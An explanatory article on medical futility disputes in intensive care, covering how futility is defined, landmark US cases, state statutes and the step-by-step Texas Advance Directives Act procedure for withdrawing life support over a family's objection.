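# Medical futility disputes: ending life support over a family's objection

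## What happens when doctors want to stop life support and the family refuses?

In a medical futility dispute, clinicians have concluded that a gravely ill patient's life support should stop, but the family (occasionally the patient) wants it to continue. Life support, or life-sustaining treatment, is treatment without which doctors expect the patient to die. The usual example is a ventilator, which breathes for the patient, but dialysis, drugs that maintain blood pressure, and tube feeding also count. Nearly all the patients are too ill to decide for themselves, so the dispute is generally between the doctor in charge and a close relative.

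Doctors commonly limit life support in intensive care. In Ethicus-2, an observational study of 199 intensive care units in 36 countries, 12,850 patients died, and doctors limited treatment in 80.9% of cases, according to *Agreement between Family Members and the Physician's View in the ICU Environment*. Doctors can withhold treatment, which means never starting it, or withdraw it, which means stopping it after it has begun. A dispute begins when the family refuses to accept the decision to do either.

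### The course of a dispute

A teaching case, Cleveland State University's *Ethics Case 5.2* (2025), describes a common starting point for these disputes. Mr Mugler, who is divorced with two adult children, has spent three weeks in a neurological intensive care unit with a breathing tube in his throat. The team kept him alive to allow time for testing and recovery, but it is now clear that he is unlikely to improve further. The doctors could open his windpipe for long-term ventilation (a tracheostomy) and run a feeding tube through his abdomen. He would then depend on this level of care long term. They could instead remove the breathing tube and keep him comfortable, in which case he would probably die within hours or days. A dispute would begin if the doctors recommended comfort care and his children refused.

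The children act as his surrogates. A surrogate speaks or decides for a patient who cannot, either because the patient chose that person earlier or because state law supplies a relative by default. Surrogates are meant to start from what the patient said or wrote while well, above all in an advance directive, a document that records treatment wishes or appoints a surrogate. Most healthy adults below old age never complete one, according to Dolgin (2020) in *Medical Disputes and Conflicting Values*. Without such guidance, the surrogate turns to substituted judgment, deciding as the patient would have decided. Dolgin calls this a "fragile subjunctive". The children may be reporting their father's values or their own, and nobody at the bedside can check. If nobody can tell what the patient would have wanted, the standard becomes best interests, or what is best for this patient all things considered.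 Stanford University's teaching notes give best interests as the usual standard for young children from the outset, because they have never had settled wishes about treatment.

Doctors first talk with the family, but these talks involve less negotiation than families might expect. *How doctors actually (do not) involve families in decisions*, a qualitative study of intensive care, found that doctors in adult units almost never asked relatives directly for their opinion on the decision, though they had told them their input would be needed. In every kind of unit, doctors rarely asked for consent and more often proposed a decision and explained their reasons at length. Some ethicists advise setting benchmarks early, such as a promise to discuss, after three days on a ventilator, the patient's chances of coming off it. One ethicist interviewed in *Ethicists often called to resolve conflicts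 over aggressive care* says this gives the family notice that a decision is coming.

When the relatives still refuse, doctors usually wait. *Team-family conflicts over end-of-life decisions in ICU* reports complete answers from 160 of the 186 French intensive care doctors approached. They said conflict arose mainly when relatives wanted treatment that the doctors thought unreasonable, and they relied on repeated meetings to resolve it. In most cases they suspended the decision at least for a time. They seldom called in a palliative care team, a mediator or a local ethics service.

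American hospitals can turn to ethics services. An ethics consultant, commonly a clinician with some training in bioethics, works with the people involved in a single case. An ethics committee is a larger standing body of doctors, nurses, social workers, clergy and lay members that also writes policy and reviews cases, though in some hospitals the two overlap. Dolgin describes a consultation over "Eddie", a 68-year-old with failing heart and kidneys whose doctors thought dialysis was only adding to his suffering. Eddie sometimes said he wanted it to end and sometimes that his wife should decide. His wife thought that agreeing to stop would be "playing God". The consultants held meetings, looked for another care facility she might accept, arranged support for her grief and let time pass. They agreed with the doctors that dialysis offered little medical benefit, but did not press for it to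 end. Dolgin considers this a success and a reason to prefer consultation to courts. However, it is a single case from a service whose work she admires, and the conflict eased largely because the family got its way.

If Mr Mugler's doctors are not willing to do that, they can open a formal procedure. The best-known model comes from five critical care societies, for which Bosslet, Pope and colleagues (2015) wrote *An Official ATS/AACN/ACCP/ESICM/SCCM Policy Statement*. A summary of the steps appears in the American Thoracic Society's *Managing Requests for Inappropriate Therapies*:

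1. The doctors bring in expert consultants to help reach an agreement, before the procedure starts and throughout it.
2. They tell the children in writing that the procedure has begun, what its steps are and how long it should take.
3. A second doctor checks both the prognosis and the judgment that the treatment is inappropriate.
4. An interdisciplinary hospital committee reviews the case. If it sides with the children, the doctors provide the treatment or transfer the patient to someone who will.
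5. If the committee sides with the doctors, the hospital helps look for another institution willing to treat him.
6. If nobody will take him, the hospital informs the children of their right to an independent appeal.
7. If they do not appeal, or lose, the doctors may stop the ventilator, and they continue with palliative care.

The last step is unilateral withdrawal, in which clinicians stop life-sustaining treatment without the agreement of the patient or family. The transfer offered before this step usually has little chance of happening, because another hospital would have to accept a patient whose own doctors and ethics committee have already called further treatment pointless. The law professor Nora O'Callaghan, whom Dolgin cites, thinks very few hospitals would.

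Either side can also go to court. The family may ask a judge to forbid the withdrawal, and the hospital may ask the judge to appoint a different surrogate. In England and Wales, doctors must go to court once the disagreement becomes intractable, according to *Exploring physician approaches to conflict resolution in end-of-life decisions*. Dolgin writes that most such lawsuits in the United States start after the patient has died, so the judge is deciding liability after treatment has ended.

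### How many disputes last

Conflict of some sort is common in intensive care. *Surrogate Wars*, a paper on conflicts with surrogates, cites one study that found conflict in a third of cases and another, by Schuster and colleagues, that found it in 63% of admissions. But Schuster's team asked doctors and surrogates about any disagreement, "including conflicts and negative feelings", and counted an admission if either reported some, so even a brusque conversation would count. Neither figure measures how often a family and a hospital are still deadlocked after weeks of talking.

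The most direct evidence comes from one hospital. *Declining to Provide or Continue Requested Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Rubin, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 2,015 ethics consultations there between 2000 and 2020. The hospital began its formal conflict procedure eleven times, for ten patients, or in about one consultation in 180. The committee recommended withdrawal every time. Seven of the procedures were never completed because the patient died or moved elsewhere, or the family obtained an injunction. In the other four, doctors withdrew treatment an average of 25 days after the ethics consultation. Some surrogates were distressed and took legal action, while others seemed relieved that the final decision was no longer theirs.

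These numbers count ethics consultations, which are already a selection of hard cases, so they don't give a rate per intensive care patient. They also exclude every dispute in which the doctors gave in and continued treatment. They do suggest that disputes rarely continue to the very end, even in a hospital with a procedure for handling them, and that many cases resolve with time before the committee's decision takes effect.

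### Three disputes that look similar

Sometimes the family wants to stop life support and the hospital resists. The law is much clearer in these cases, because a patient may refuse treatment and a surrogate can exercise that right on the patient's behalf, subject to the state's rules of evidence. Hospitals that ignore a refusal can have to pay large damages. *Osgood verdict reported in Med Mal* describes a jury award of slightly more than $16.5 million in a case where a Ms Osgood said she had repeatedly told staff not to continue life support if the patient could not recover.

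Everyone in a futility dispute accepts that the patient is alive, whereas a dispute over brain death is about whether the patient is alive. People in a vegetative state, for example, are awake at times but show no awareness, and they have working brain stems and often breathe unaided. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed treating irreversible coma, with no discernible activity in the central nervous system, as death. Most US states now recognise a person as dead if they have irreversibly lost all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. A ventilator can keep that person's heart beating, and relatives may reject the diagnosis or the definition. New York and New Jersey make some allowance for religious objections.

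Doctors in a futility dispute have to argue that treatment is wrong for this patient when no one else is waiting for the machine. In a shortage, by contrast, doctors may take a ventilator from one patient because another stands to gain more from it. *Developing a Thai national critical care allocation guideline during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a proposal for three-person triage committees that would apply priority criteria to each patient and reassess every 48 hours. Under such a scheme, a patient could lose a bed even though everyone agreed that the treatment was helping.

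### How the two sides changed places

In the first famous American case, it was the family who wanted to stop life support. In 1975 Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, suffered a cardiac arrest after taking sedatives and alcohol that left her in a permanent vegetative state. Her father asked to have her ventilator removed. Her doctors refused, and Dolgin reports that experts at the trial described removal as "homicide and an act of euthanasia". In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that Karen still had a right to refuse treatment and that her father could exercise it for her. *Quality of Reporting on the Vegetative State in Italian Newspapers* recounts that she turned out to be able to breathe on her own and lived for another nine years. In the 1990 case of Nancy Cruzan, the US Supreme Court assumed that a competent patient may refuse even food and water given by tube, but it allowed Missouri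 to demand clear and convincing evidence of what an incapacitated patient would have wanted.

By then, medical opinion was changing. Articles on futility had begun to appear fairly often in the mid-1980s, and by 1994 the American Medical Association's ethics code held that "patients should not be given treatments simply because they demand them". The current version, the AMA's *Medically Ineffective Interventions* (2022), puts more weight on the doctor's duty not to abandon the patient, which it presents alongside the duty to preserve the integrity of medical judgment. *Competing World Views, Professional Norms, and Conscience* quotes a writer named Trotter, who found the change strange because doctors in Missouri were testifying to a sacred pledge to preserve the life of a permanently vegetative patient at about the same time that doctors in Minnesota were saying medicine's ethical tradition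 forbade doing so.

The Minnesota patient was Helga Wanglie, who had been unconscious and on a ventilator since May 1990. Her husband and children wanted treatment to continue, and a doctor, Steven Miles, asked a court to replace her husband as her legal decision-maker. The judge refused in 1991, finding that her husband of 53 years was better suited to the role than a stranger, and she died within a week. Miles's side never asked the court to rule on the ventilator itself (Pope, 2010). Hospitals that later tried to replace a patient's legal decision-maker had more success.

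Baby K was born in Virginia in October 1992 with anencephaly, a malformation that left her permanently unconscious, with only her brain stem working. The hospital could not find another that would take her, and she moved to a nursing home on condition that the hospital would readmit her if she had trouble breathing. Her mother, who believed that all human life has value, wanted her ventilated whenever that happened. In *In the Matter of Baby "K"* (1994), the Fourth Circuit held that a federal law on emergency treatment required the hospital to provide ventilation. The mother's lawyer told the Roanoke Times that ventilation was not "physiologically futile", because it would stabilise the baby, as her mother wanted.

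Catherine Gilgunn, 71, entered Massachusetts General Hospital with a broken hip in June 1989 and had seizures that left her comatose with irreversible brain damage. Her daughter said Gilgunn had always wanted everything done, the Roanoke Times reported. The doctors consulted a hospital committee and issued a do-not-resuscitate order, and she died without a resuscitation attempt. In April 1995 a jury found that she would have wanted resuscitation and ventilation, but that such treatment would have been futile and the hospital had not been negligent, according to MDedge's *DNR orders and medical futility*.

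### Why there is no American rule

The three courts answered different questions, although the outcomes look like two wins for families and one for doctors. The Wanglie judge decided who should speak for a patient. The Baby K judges interpreted a statute about emergencies, and their ruling binds only the federal courts of one region. The Gilgunn verdict came from a jury, so it set no precedent. *The Gilgunn case* (Orr, 1999) reports that the daughter later withdrew her appeal. Legal scholars split over the verdict, with George Annas in support and Alexander Capron against. *Use of a DNR order over family objections* (Paris et al., 1999) concluded that the right to decline treatment was settled but that a doctor's right to refuse requested treatment was not.

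A later California case was more favourable to doctors. Elizabeth Alexander, who had pancreatic cancer, had asked in an advance directive for treatment to continue, but her doctors did not attempt resuscitation when her heart failed. Her children sued, and in 2018 an appeal court found for the hospital. The court relied on a state statute that lets doctors decline to provide "medically ineffective" care, so the decision carries little weight in states with different statutes.

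State laws differ. *US State Statutes Addressing Unilateral Clinician Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Piscitello, Huber and colleagues, 2025) examined the laws of all fifty states and the District of Columbia. Forty-nine support a clinician's refusal of at least one form of life-sustaining treatment, but the conditions vary. Of the 32 that permit refusal on medical grounds, 19 require treatment to continue until the patient transfers, and only four say that doctors may stop if no transfer is possible. Nine require a second opinion and four require a committee review. Pope lists Idaho and Oklahoma among the places that prohibit stopping without consent, and finds that the law in most states is not clear either way.

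Doctors have mostly not used these laws. Dolgin attributes this to fear of lawsuits, since few of the statutes make clear when a doctor can stop treatment without legal risk. The main exception is Texas, which gives legal immunity to doctors who follow a set procedure. Much of the uncertainty comes from the wording. By Dolgin's count, about ten states let doctors refuse "medically ineffective" treatment, but only four of them define the phrase.

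## What does it mean to call treatment futile?

The 1994 Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act, a model law that several states have adopted, uses the phrase "medically ineffective", which its drafters defined as treatment that would not offer the patient "any significant benefit". This definition leaves open what counts as a benefit and when a benefit is significant. For example, a ventilator kept Helga Wanglie alive into 1991, and her husband thought this benefited her, but her doctors disagreed.

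Calling a treatment "futile" means little until the speaker says what the treatment is for and how small the chance of achieving it must be before doctors may stop trying. Writers on the subject have defined futility in four main ways, and the same treatment can be futile under one definition and successful under another.

### Treatment that cannot work

In the narrowest sense, called physiological futility, a treatment is futile if it cannot produce its intended effect on the body. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy on withdrawing and withholding* gives the example of an antimicrobial drug used against a germ known to resist it. A doctor who refuses to prescribe the drug is making a factual claim that another doctor can check, and the family's values don't affect whether it is true.

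This sense seldom fits a dispute over withdrawing life support, because the equipment usually works as intended. A ventilator can move air and a dialysis machine can remove waste even in a patient who will never wake.

Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) shows a limit of the physiological definition of futility. In Dignitas' *Futility Recast*, an essay in a bioethics journal, an intensive care doctor compares two patients. One is already on the highest ventilator settings and the highest doses of drugs to hold up blood pressure when the heart stops. CPR will not restart this patient's circulation, so the doctor need not offer it. The other is dying of widespread cancer. CPR might restore this patient's pulse for a short time, but the patient will almost certainly never leave hospital. Whether CPR is futile here depends on which goal it is meant to achieve, and the physiological definition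 gives the doctor no reason to choose leaving hospital over restoring a pulse.

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker thinks that defining futile treatment as treatment with no effect is close to useless. Doctors do not continue such treatment for long, she says in *When is the ICU Inappropriate?* (2015), so a rule that lets them refuse nothing else settles very few disputes.

### Treatment that almost never works

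A treatment is quantitatively futile if its chance of success is too low to justify trying it. In the best-known version of this idea, *Medical Futility: Its Meaning and Ethical Implications* (1990), Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed that doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it has failed in the last 100 comparable cases.

Schneiderman, a physician, defended the rule before the President's Council on Bioethics, a US government advisory body (*Meeting Transcript*, 2008). He argued that doctors can never prove a treatment will fail next time, because it could succeed after any number of failures. Early guidelines called for attempting resuscitation unless there were "zero survivors", but that doesn't help a doctor who doesn't know how many attempts the zero refers to, so someone has to choose that number.

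At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 failures in a row rule out a success rate above about 3%, but they do not rule out a rate of 1% or 2%. If a treatment works in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it fails in 100 independent cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. For a treatment that saves three patients in every hundred, this is 0.97^100, or about 5%.

More generally, the highest success rate compatible with *n* straight failures is roughly 3 divided by *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 failures, the limit is about 0.3%.

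| Cases, all failures | Highest true success rate compatible with them (95% confidence) | Chance of such a run if the treatment works once in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 37% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 5% |
| 398 | 0.75% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.004% |

Supporters of the rule often describe it more strictly than this. In the same 2015 interview, Jecker gave the standard as a "1 in 100 chance of being successful". But a treatment that works once in 100 times on average has more than a one-in-three chance of failing 100 times in a row. To be confident that the true rate is below 1%, doctors need to see about 300 failures in a row.

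Schneiderman also told the council that he and his co-authors chose one in 100 because scientists use a P value of 0.01. This is a poor reason, because a P value measures how surprising the results would be if the treatment did nothing. It doesn't help decide how small a chance of survival is worth having.

Schneiderman's own best example is a hard case for the rule. Rubenfeld and Crawford, at the University of Washington, reviewed 398 bone marrow transplant patients who had gone on a ventilator with several organs failing. All had died. They concluded that if doctors could not agree to stop after 400 such patients, they were unlikely to agree on a limit anywhere. Schneiderman added that reviewing the results after the first 100 patients would have spared nearly 300 others a burdensome death in intensive care.

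That is true in hindsight. But after the first 100 deaths, the survival rate could still have been close to 3%, and at that rate about nine of the next 298 patients would have lived. A doctor who stopped then would have had to decide that sparing some 290 people treatment that would not save them was worth the possible loss of nine. Many people would agree, but that is a value judgment.

The rule also depends on which cases count as comparable. Suppose a hospital has ventilated 1,000 transplant patients and five went home, a success rate of 0.5%. If all five were among the 100 patients whose livers and kidneys still worked, the rate was 5% in that group and zero in the other 900. A doctor treating a patient with a working liver and kidneys could estimate the chance of success at 5% or 0.5%, depending on which group the doctor used. But if the doctor matches the patient on too many details,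 no hospital will have seen 100 similar people. Old cases may also mislead if treatment has since improved.

A treatment's record of failure may partly reflect doctors' own decisions. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that when doctors declare treatment futile and withdraw it, the resulting deaths make the illness look more lethal. They also call any particular cut-off for futility arbitrary, since a patient facing certain death may reasonably want a treatment with a very low chance of success.

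In one study, 32% of family members said they would continue life support if the doctor put the chance of survival below 1%, and 18% would continue even at 0% (Kon, Shepard and colleagues, 2016, *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions*). The 18% may mostly reflect distrust of the prognosis, since 40% of the relatives did not believe that doctors can accurately predict a zero chance of survival.

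### Treatment whose result is not worth having

Qualitative futility concerns treatment that works but leaves the patient in a condition that, on this view, medicine has no duty to maintain. Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen distinguished an effect on the body from a benefit to the patient, and held that something is a benefit only if the patient can appreciate it. By that standard, treatment that only preserves permanent unconsciousness is futile however long it keeps the patient alive. Prince and colleagues give the example of bowel surgery on a permanently unconscious patient, which could successfully clear a blockage without the patient ever being aware of it.

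The 1990 proposal also counted treatment as futile if the patient could never survive outside intensive care. Schneiderman drew on a passage in Plato's *Republic* about Asclepius, the legendary physician, who would not prescribe a regimen that only prolonged a life taken up entirely with illness. He and his coauthors later widened the test to include patients who could never leave an acute hospital. He told the President's Council on Bioethics that they did so because many outcome studies measure discharge from hospital. That seems a weak reason, since the change counts more patients' treatment as futile to suit the available data.

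The proposal is hardest to apply when a patient is awake, because its two tests can conflict. A man whose lungs are too damaged for him ever to leave intensive care may still follow the news and enjoy his daughter's visits. His ventilator is futile by the test of leaving hospital, but not by the test of benefit, because he appreciates being alive. Calling it futile depends on a view about what sort of life is enough, which he may not share.

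Permanent unconsciousness is easier to defend as a limit on treatment, because the patient will never experience what the treatment achieves. But a family that values life for its own sake does not accept that a benefit has to be felt. Baby K's mother held this view, which no medical test could have disproved.

### Treatment that cannot give the patient what they want

Under a fourth definition, treatment is futile if it is unlikely to achieve the patient's own goals, and only the patient or surrogate can say what would count as success.

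Kon and colleagues describe a woman with end-stage cancer who will never leave hospital but wants to stay alive until her daughter arrives from far away. A few days on a ventilator would be futile if the test is whether she can leave hospital, but could fully achieve her own goal. Kon and colleagues would let doctors agree to treat her for a limited time. Schneiderman would also make an exception for such a patient, but as an act of compassion rather than a duty.

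Under this definition, a ventilator that keeps a patient alive is never futile if the patient's goal is to live as long as possible, so doctors cannot cite futility as a reason to stop it. Critics of this approach reply that doctors do not have to provide whatever serves a patient's goals. A doctor should refuse to prescribe anabolic steroids to a bodybuilder, for example, even though they would build muscle. But the doctor's reason for refusing is that steroids are harmful, and often illegal to prescribe for this purpose. If doctors are right to refuse a patient who wants to live as long as possible, they also need a reason other than futility.

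Treatment goals usually come from a surrogate, and Prince and colleagues cite research finding that surrogates misjudged what the patient wanted in a third to a half of cases.

### The case against the word

Robert Truog, Allan Brett and Joel Frader argued in *The Problem with Futility* (1992) that doctors should largely give up the term. Their main complaint, quoted in a letter collected in Solomon, Lewis and colleagues' *Futility as a Criterion in Limiting Treatment*, was that futility's "promise of objectivity can rarely be fulfilled". Doctors who call treatment futile have usually chosen a goal, such as survival outside hospital, and decided what chance of reaching it is too small to justify treatment, even though they appear to be reporting only a medical fact. Medical training does not give them special authority over either choice. Veatch and Spicer similarly argued in *Futile Care*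 (1993) that in virtually all futility disputes the two sides do not really disagree about whether the treatment will have an effect.

The critics also worried that the word can conceal rationing. A doctor may tell a family that nothing more can help when the real reason for stopping treatment is that the bed is expensive or someone else needs it. Prince and colleagues report that some doctors do this. The family then cannot challenge the decision properly, because they do not know why it was made.

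In one of his replies, Schneiderman told the council that the physiological definition is itself a value judgment, because a doctor who adopts it has decided to count a working organ as success. He has a point, because doctors can mistake a treatment's effect for a benefit, as they did with strict blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes. In trials, the treatment lowered blood sugar as intended but did not reduce deaths, and it caused more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. However, doctors and patients could agree on what would have counted as a benefit there, since nearly every diabetic wants to avoid an early death, while the two sides in a futility dispute cannot agree on what counts as one.

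Schneiderman compared doctors applying a futility threshold to jurors, who may convict someone of murder without being certain if they have no reasonable doubt. But the law sets that standard publicly and applies it to every defendant. The comparison therefore supports a threshold chosen by society much more than one that an individual doctor or hospital applies to a family that has never heard of it. Schneiderman himself has said that the profession or society might prefer different odds. He and his critics therefore agree that the threshold is a value judgment, but disagree about who should make it.

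Jecker and Schneiderman answered the charge that futility judgments conceal rationing by distinguishing the two. Treatment is futile if it offers this patient no benefit, whereas rationing withholds something beneficial so that others can have it. They thought rationing decisions belonged in general policy, not at the bedside. The distinction is sensible, and a doctor who kept to it would have to admit when cost was the reason for withholding treatment. But doctors can ignore it, and the vagueness of the word "futile" makes that easier.

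In his last reply, he warned about what would happen if the word disappeared. He quoted the council's chairman, Edmund Pellegrino, who had written that people who want to abandon the concept go on making such decisions with "more or less, covert definitions". Events over the next twenty years give some support to that prediction.

### The 2015 statement

In 1991 the American Thoracic Society, which represents lung and critical care specialists, called treatment futile if it was highly unlikely to lead to "meaningful survival" and said that doctors could withdraw it without consent. By 2015 the society had changed its position and, with four other critical care societies, adopted the statement by Bosslet and colleagues, which reserves "futile" for the rare cases in which treatment cannot achieve its intended physiological goal. The societies had largely accepted the view of Truog, who co-wrote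 the statement, on how the word should be used.

The statement gives doctors a series of questions for sorting disputed requests, which the American Thoracic Society presents as a flow chart. The first question is whether available treatment can achieve the physiological goal. If it can't, the treatment is futile and doctors should not provide it, but they should still explain why and support the family.

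If the treatment could work, doctors ask whether an established law, court precedent or policy clearly governs the request. "Legally proscribed" treatment is treatment that such a rule forbids. The standard example is a family's request that their father receive a liver before the people above him on the waiting list. "Legally discretionary" treatment is treatment that a rule permits doctors to refuse. A vague statute about "medically ineffective" care may not qualify, because the rule has to govern the request clearly.

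Most disputes over life support fall into the remaining category, which the statement calls potentially inappropriate treatment. The treatment has at least some chance of doing what the patient or surrogate wants, but clinicians believe competing ethical considerations justify refusing it. Examples from the American Thoracic Society include starting dialysis for a patient in a persistent vegetative state and keeping a patient with widely metastatic cancer on a ventilator. The word "potentially" means the question is open until the hospital has reviewed it.

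That review is the seven-step procedure open to Mr Mugler's doctors, and its stages can catch different mistakes. The consultants may find that the dispute is only a misunderstanding, and the second doctor may find that the prognosis is wrong. Committee members from outside medicine may not share the doctors' view of what sort of survival is worthwhile. The search for another hospital tests whether the wider profession shares the team's view, and an outside appeal, usually to a court, guards against a committee too close to its colleagues.

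Some patients will die before anyone can complete these steps. The American Thoracic Society's examples include a surgeon who refuses to operate on a perforated bowel in a patient with advanced liver disease who needs three drugs to maintain blood pressure. Doctors may refuse at once if they are highly certain that the request is outside accepted practice, but they should complete as much of the review as time allows. The society suggests good questions for doctors to ask themselves, such as whether they would be willing to defend their reasons in court and whether the patient's race or ability to pay has influenced them, but nobody else hears the answers until it is too late to help the patient.

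Neither side was entirely happy with the statement. Thaddeus Pope, a law professor who co-wrote it, said it arguably narrowed doctors' discretion, though many had hoped for more. Schneiderman thought the new term was no clearer than the old one. In *When is the ICU Inappropriate?* he asked, "Inappropriate to whom? Inappropriate how?" *Physicians' perspective on potentially non-beneficial treatment when assessing patients with advanced disease* notes that the statement also gives no guidance on how likely success must be to justify treatment.

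### The definition comes back

In 2016, Kon and colleagues, writing for the ethics committee of the Society of Critical Care Medicine, one of the five societies, observed that the 2015 statement gave examples of potentially inappropriate treatment but did not clearly explain what they had in common. They proposed a definition under which intensive care is generally inappropriate if there is no reasonable expectation that the patient will survive outside an acute hospital, or if there is no reasonable expectation that the patient's brain will recover enough to perceive the benefits of treatment.

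Kon and colleagues' definition is nearly the same as Schneiderman's qualitative futility, but it has a different use. Schneiderman used his definition to set out when doctors had no duty to treat. Under Kon and colleagues' definition, doctors decide when to open the seven-step review, and hospitals that prefer never to overrule a family are not bound by it. But in an emergency the difference almost disappears, because doctors who think a patient meets the definition should refuse the treatment without waiting for the review to finish.

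Kon and colleagues based their definition partly on surveys. In three studies, more than 95% of doctors said they would not want CPR or a ventilator if they were permanently unconscious. In another study, 94% of patients with chronic lung disease said they would not want a ventilator in a permanent coma, but only 58% of homeless people said the same. The agreement looks wider than it is because Kon and colleagues left out research from Asia and the Middle East, on the grounds that people there tend to have different standards of futility.

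Even a true majority would not give the committee the proof it needs. If 94% of similar patients would refuse a ventilator, a doctor who knows nothing else about an unconscious patient should guess that the patient would refuse too. But the figure does not show that the other 6% are wrong to want one, and a family who insists that their mother was among them may be right. Another study found that 90% of patients agreed that doctors need not offer a ventilator they judge futile, but this finding means little unless the patients and the doctors meant the same thing by "futile".

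### Can a fair procedure replace a definition?

The case for relying on procedure is that people will not agree on a definition of futility. The American Medical Association's ethics council (CEJA) reached this view in *Medical Futility in End-of-Life Care* (1996), which describes futility as a term whose meaning "inherently involves a value judgment". Doctors and families who cannot agree on which lives medicine should prolong may still agree on who should hear both sides and how. People who lose in court often accept the judgment, even when they think it mistaken, because they had a proper hearing.

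But courts apply law, and a hospital committee needs a standard to apply too. A committee hearing the case of the man who is awake but can never leave intensive care has to decide whether survival outside hospital matters. Each member will bring some answer to that question, even if the hospital's policy doesn't give one. Prince and colleagues report the criticism that such committees simply move the decision from one group of doctors to another. They argue that without a workable standard, there may be no way to make these decisions consistently, so similar patients could receive different answers from nearby hospitals. The standard is even more important in Texas, where committees have the power to end a dispute.

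The lack of a standard also makes it hard to tell whether a procedure is fair. At the hospital that Rubin and colleagues studied, the committee recommended withdrawal in all eleven cases. Perhaps the doctors brought only clear cases, or the committee members thought too much like the doctors. An outsider could begin to tell which by comparing the cases with a written standard, but not by checking that the committee followed every step of the procedure.

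Schneiderman helped run a conference for people from 39 California hospitals, where he noticed that the doctors tended to ask for specific definitions of futility while the lawyers and judges wanted procedures to protect vulnerable patients. His observation suggests that hospitals need both. Most of the hospitals had independently written similar definitions, so agreement within the profession may be easier to reach than the critics suggest. This doesn't show that the public would agree with the profession, and few of those at the conference were there to speak for families.

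A procedure can correct mistakes and give the family a hearing, but it cannot supply the committee's standard for deciding. Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu, two of Prince's co-authors, have suggested surveying the public to find out which limits most people would accept. Those limits would still involve a value judgment, and a family in the minority could still object to it. But a hospital could publish the limits in advance, so the family could argue about whether their relative falls within them instead of guessing what the committee thinks a life should be like.

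## How does the Texas procedure work, and how often is it used?

The Texas Advance Directives Act, passed in 1999, lets a hospital stop life support over a family's objection if a hospital committee agrees with the doctor and no other provider accepts the patient within a fixed waiting period. The committees had no written standard for their decisions until 2023. Doctors and hospitals that follow the procedure are immune from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline.

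In June 1997 Governor George W. Bush vetoed an earlier version of the Act, objecting that it would let doctors deny life-sustaining treatment to patients who wanted it. Pope (2016) recounts in *Texas Advance Directives Act* that at least 24 organisations then negotiated a new text, including the state's hospital and medical associations and two pro-life groups, Texas Right to Life and Texas Alliance for Life. The version Bush signed on 18 June 1999 still let doctors deny life-sustaining treatment that patients wanted, but with safeguards that the coalition had agreed on.

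### From refusal to withdrawal

The procedure is in section 166.046 of the Texas Health and Safety Code. The older version, which includes amendments from 2003 and 2015, is *Procedure if Not Effectuating a Directive or Treatment Decision* (2019). A state law, HB 3162, changed the rules effective 1 September 2023, and the current version is *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023).

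Suppose Mr Mugler, the man with the breathing tube, were in a Texas hospital and his children insisted on keeping the ventilator. Only the attending physician, the doctor in charge of his care, can start the procedure, and does so by refusing their request. Pope notes that the doctor doesn't have to try mediation first, though most do. The ventilator stays on during the review.

The hospital then tells the children when a committee will meet. It must give them seven calendar days' notice, up from 48 hours under the old rules, unless both sides agree to meet sooner. The children also receive a plain-language statement of their rights and a state list of organisations that might help with a transfer. According to Pope, in September 2015 the list had only three healthcare providers, four law firms and two advocacy groups.

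The attending physician may not sit on the committee, but the Act sets almost no other rules about its members. The old rules let the children attend the meeting but gave them no right to speak or bring a lawyer. They may now argue their case and respond to what the doctors present. Close relatives may also come, as may up to four other people, such as a lawyer or an outside doctor. The children and the treating team then leave, and the committee deliberates in private.

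If the committee sides with the children, the doctor must try to find someone willing to treat their father, and no deadline applies. If it sides with the doctor, the children receive a written decision. Since 2023, that decision has had to include the committee's reasoning, the main medical conditions it identified, and the facilities that had already refused him, along with any reasons they gave.

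The search for another hospital now begins once the hospital has given notice of the meeting, rather than after the decision, as under the old rules. The patient pays for any transfer. If nobody accepts him, the hospital's duty to provide life support ends after 25 days, up from ten under the old rules. The hospital must still provide pain relief and other comfort care. Since 2015 it has also had to continue tube feeding unless one of five exceptions applies, such as a reasonable medical judgment that feeding would hasten his death.

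The fastest lawful timetable for Mr Mugler, if his doctor refused on 2 March, would be as follows:

| Step | Old rules, 2009 | New rules, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor refuses and hospital gives notice | 2 March | 2 March |
| Search for a transfer begins | 4 March | 2 March |
| Committee meets and gives its written decision | 4 March | 9 March |
| Last day on which the hospital must provide the ventilator | 14 March | 3 April |
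| First day on which doctors may stop it | 15 March | 4 April |
| Time from notice to withdrawal | 13 days | 33 days |

A hospital can skip nearly all of this if a patient whose case it has already reviewed returns within six months of the decision. The attending physician and a doctor from the committee need only record that the patient has not improved since then.

### Operations that delay the clock

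Mr Mugler would need two operations for long-term care, a tracheostomy and the placement of a feeding tube through his abdomen. A long-term facility might not accept him without them, but the old section did not require his doctors to perform operations they thought pointless.

HB 3162 deals with these two operations. When a facility refuses him, hospital staff must now ask whether either operation would make it more likely to accept him. If so, a doctor must operate, provided the children consent, the hospital has the means, and the doctor who would operate judges the operation to be within accepted practice and not medically inappropriate. A surgeon who shares the team's view of the case can therefore decline under the last condition.

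The 25 days start only after the operation. If a surgeon performed Mr Mugler's tracheostomy on 16 March 2026, the hospital would have to provide the ventilator until 10 April. According to the Texas Hospital Association's *House Bill 3162* (2023), a guide for member hospitals, the law sets no timetable for the operation, so any delay in performing it also extends the wait. Once the 25 days have begun, only a court can extend them.

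### What a court can do

The children can ask a district or county court for more time. The court may grant it only if it finds, by a preponderance of the evidence, a reasonable expectation that a willing doctor or facility will come forward in the added time.

Under this test the judge does not decide whether the committee was right. A neurologist's testimony that the father could recover would help his children only if it made another hospital more likely to take him. A letter from a nursing facility that expects a free bed in two weeks would probably help them more. Pope lists several families who obtained temporary orders anyway, and others whom the courts turned down.

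### Why doctors would bother

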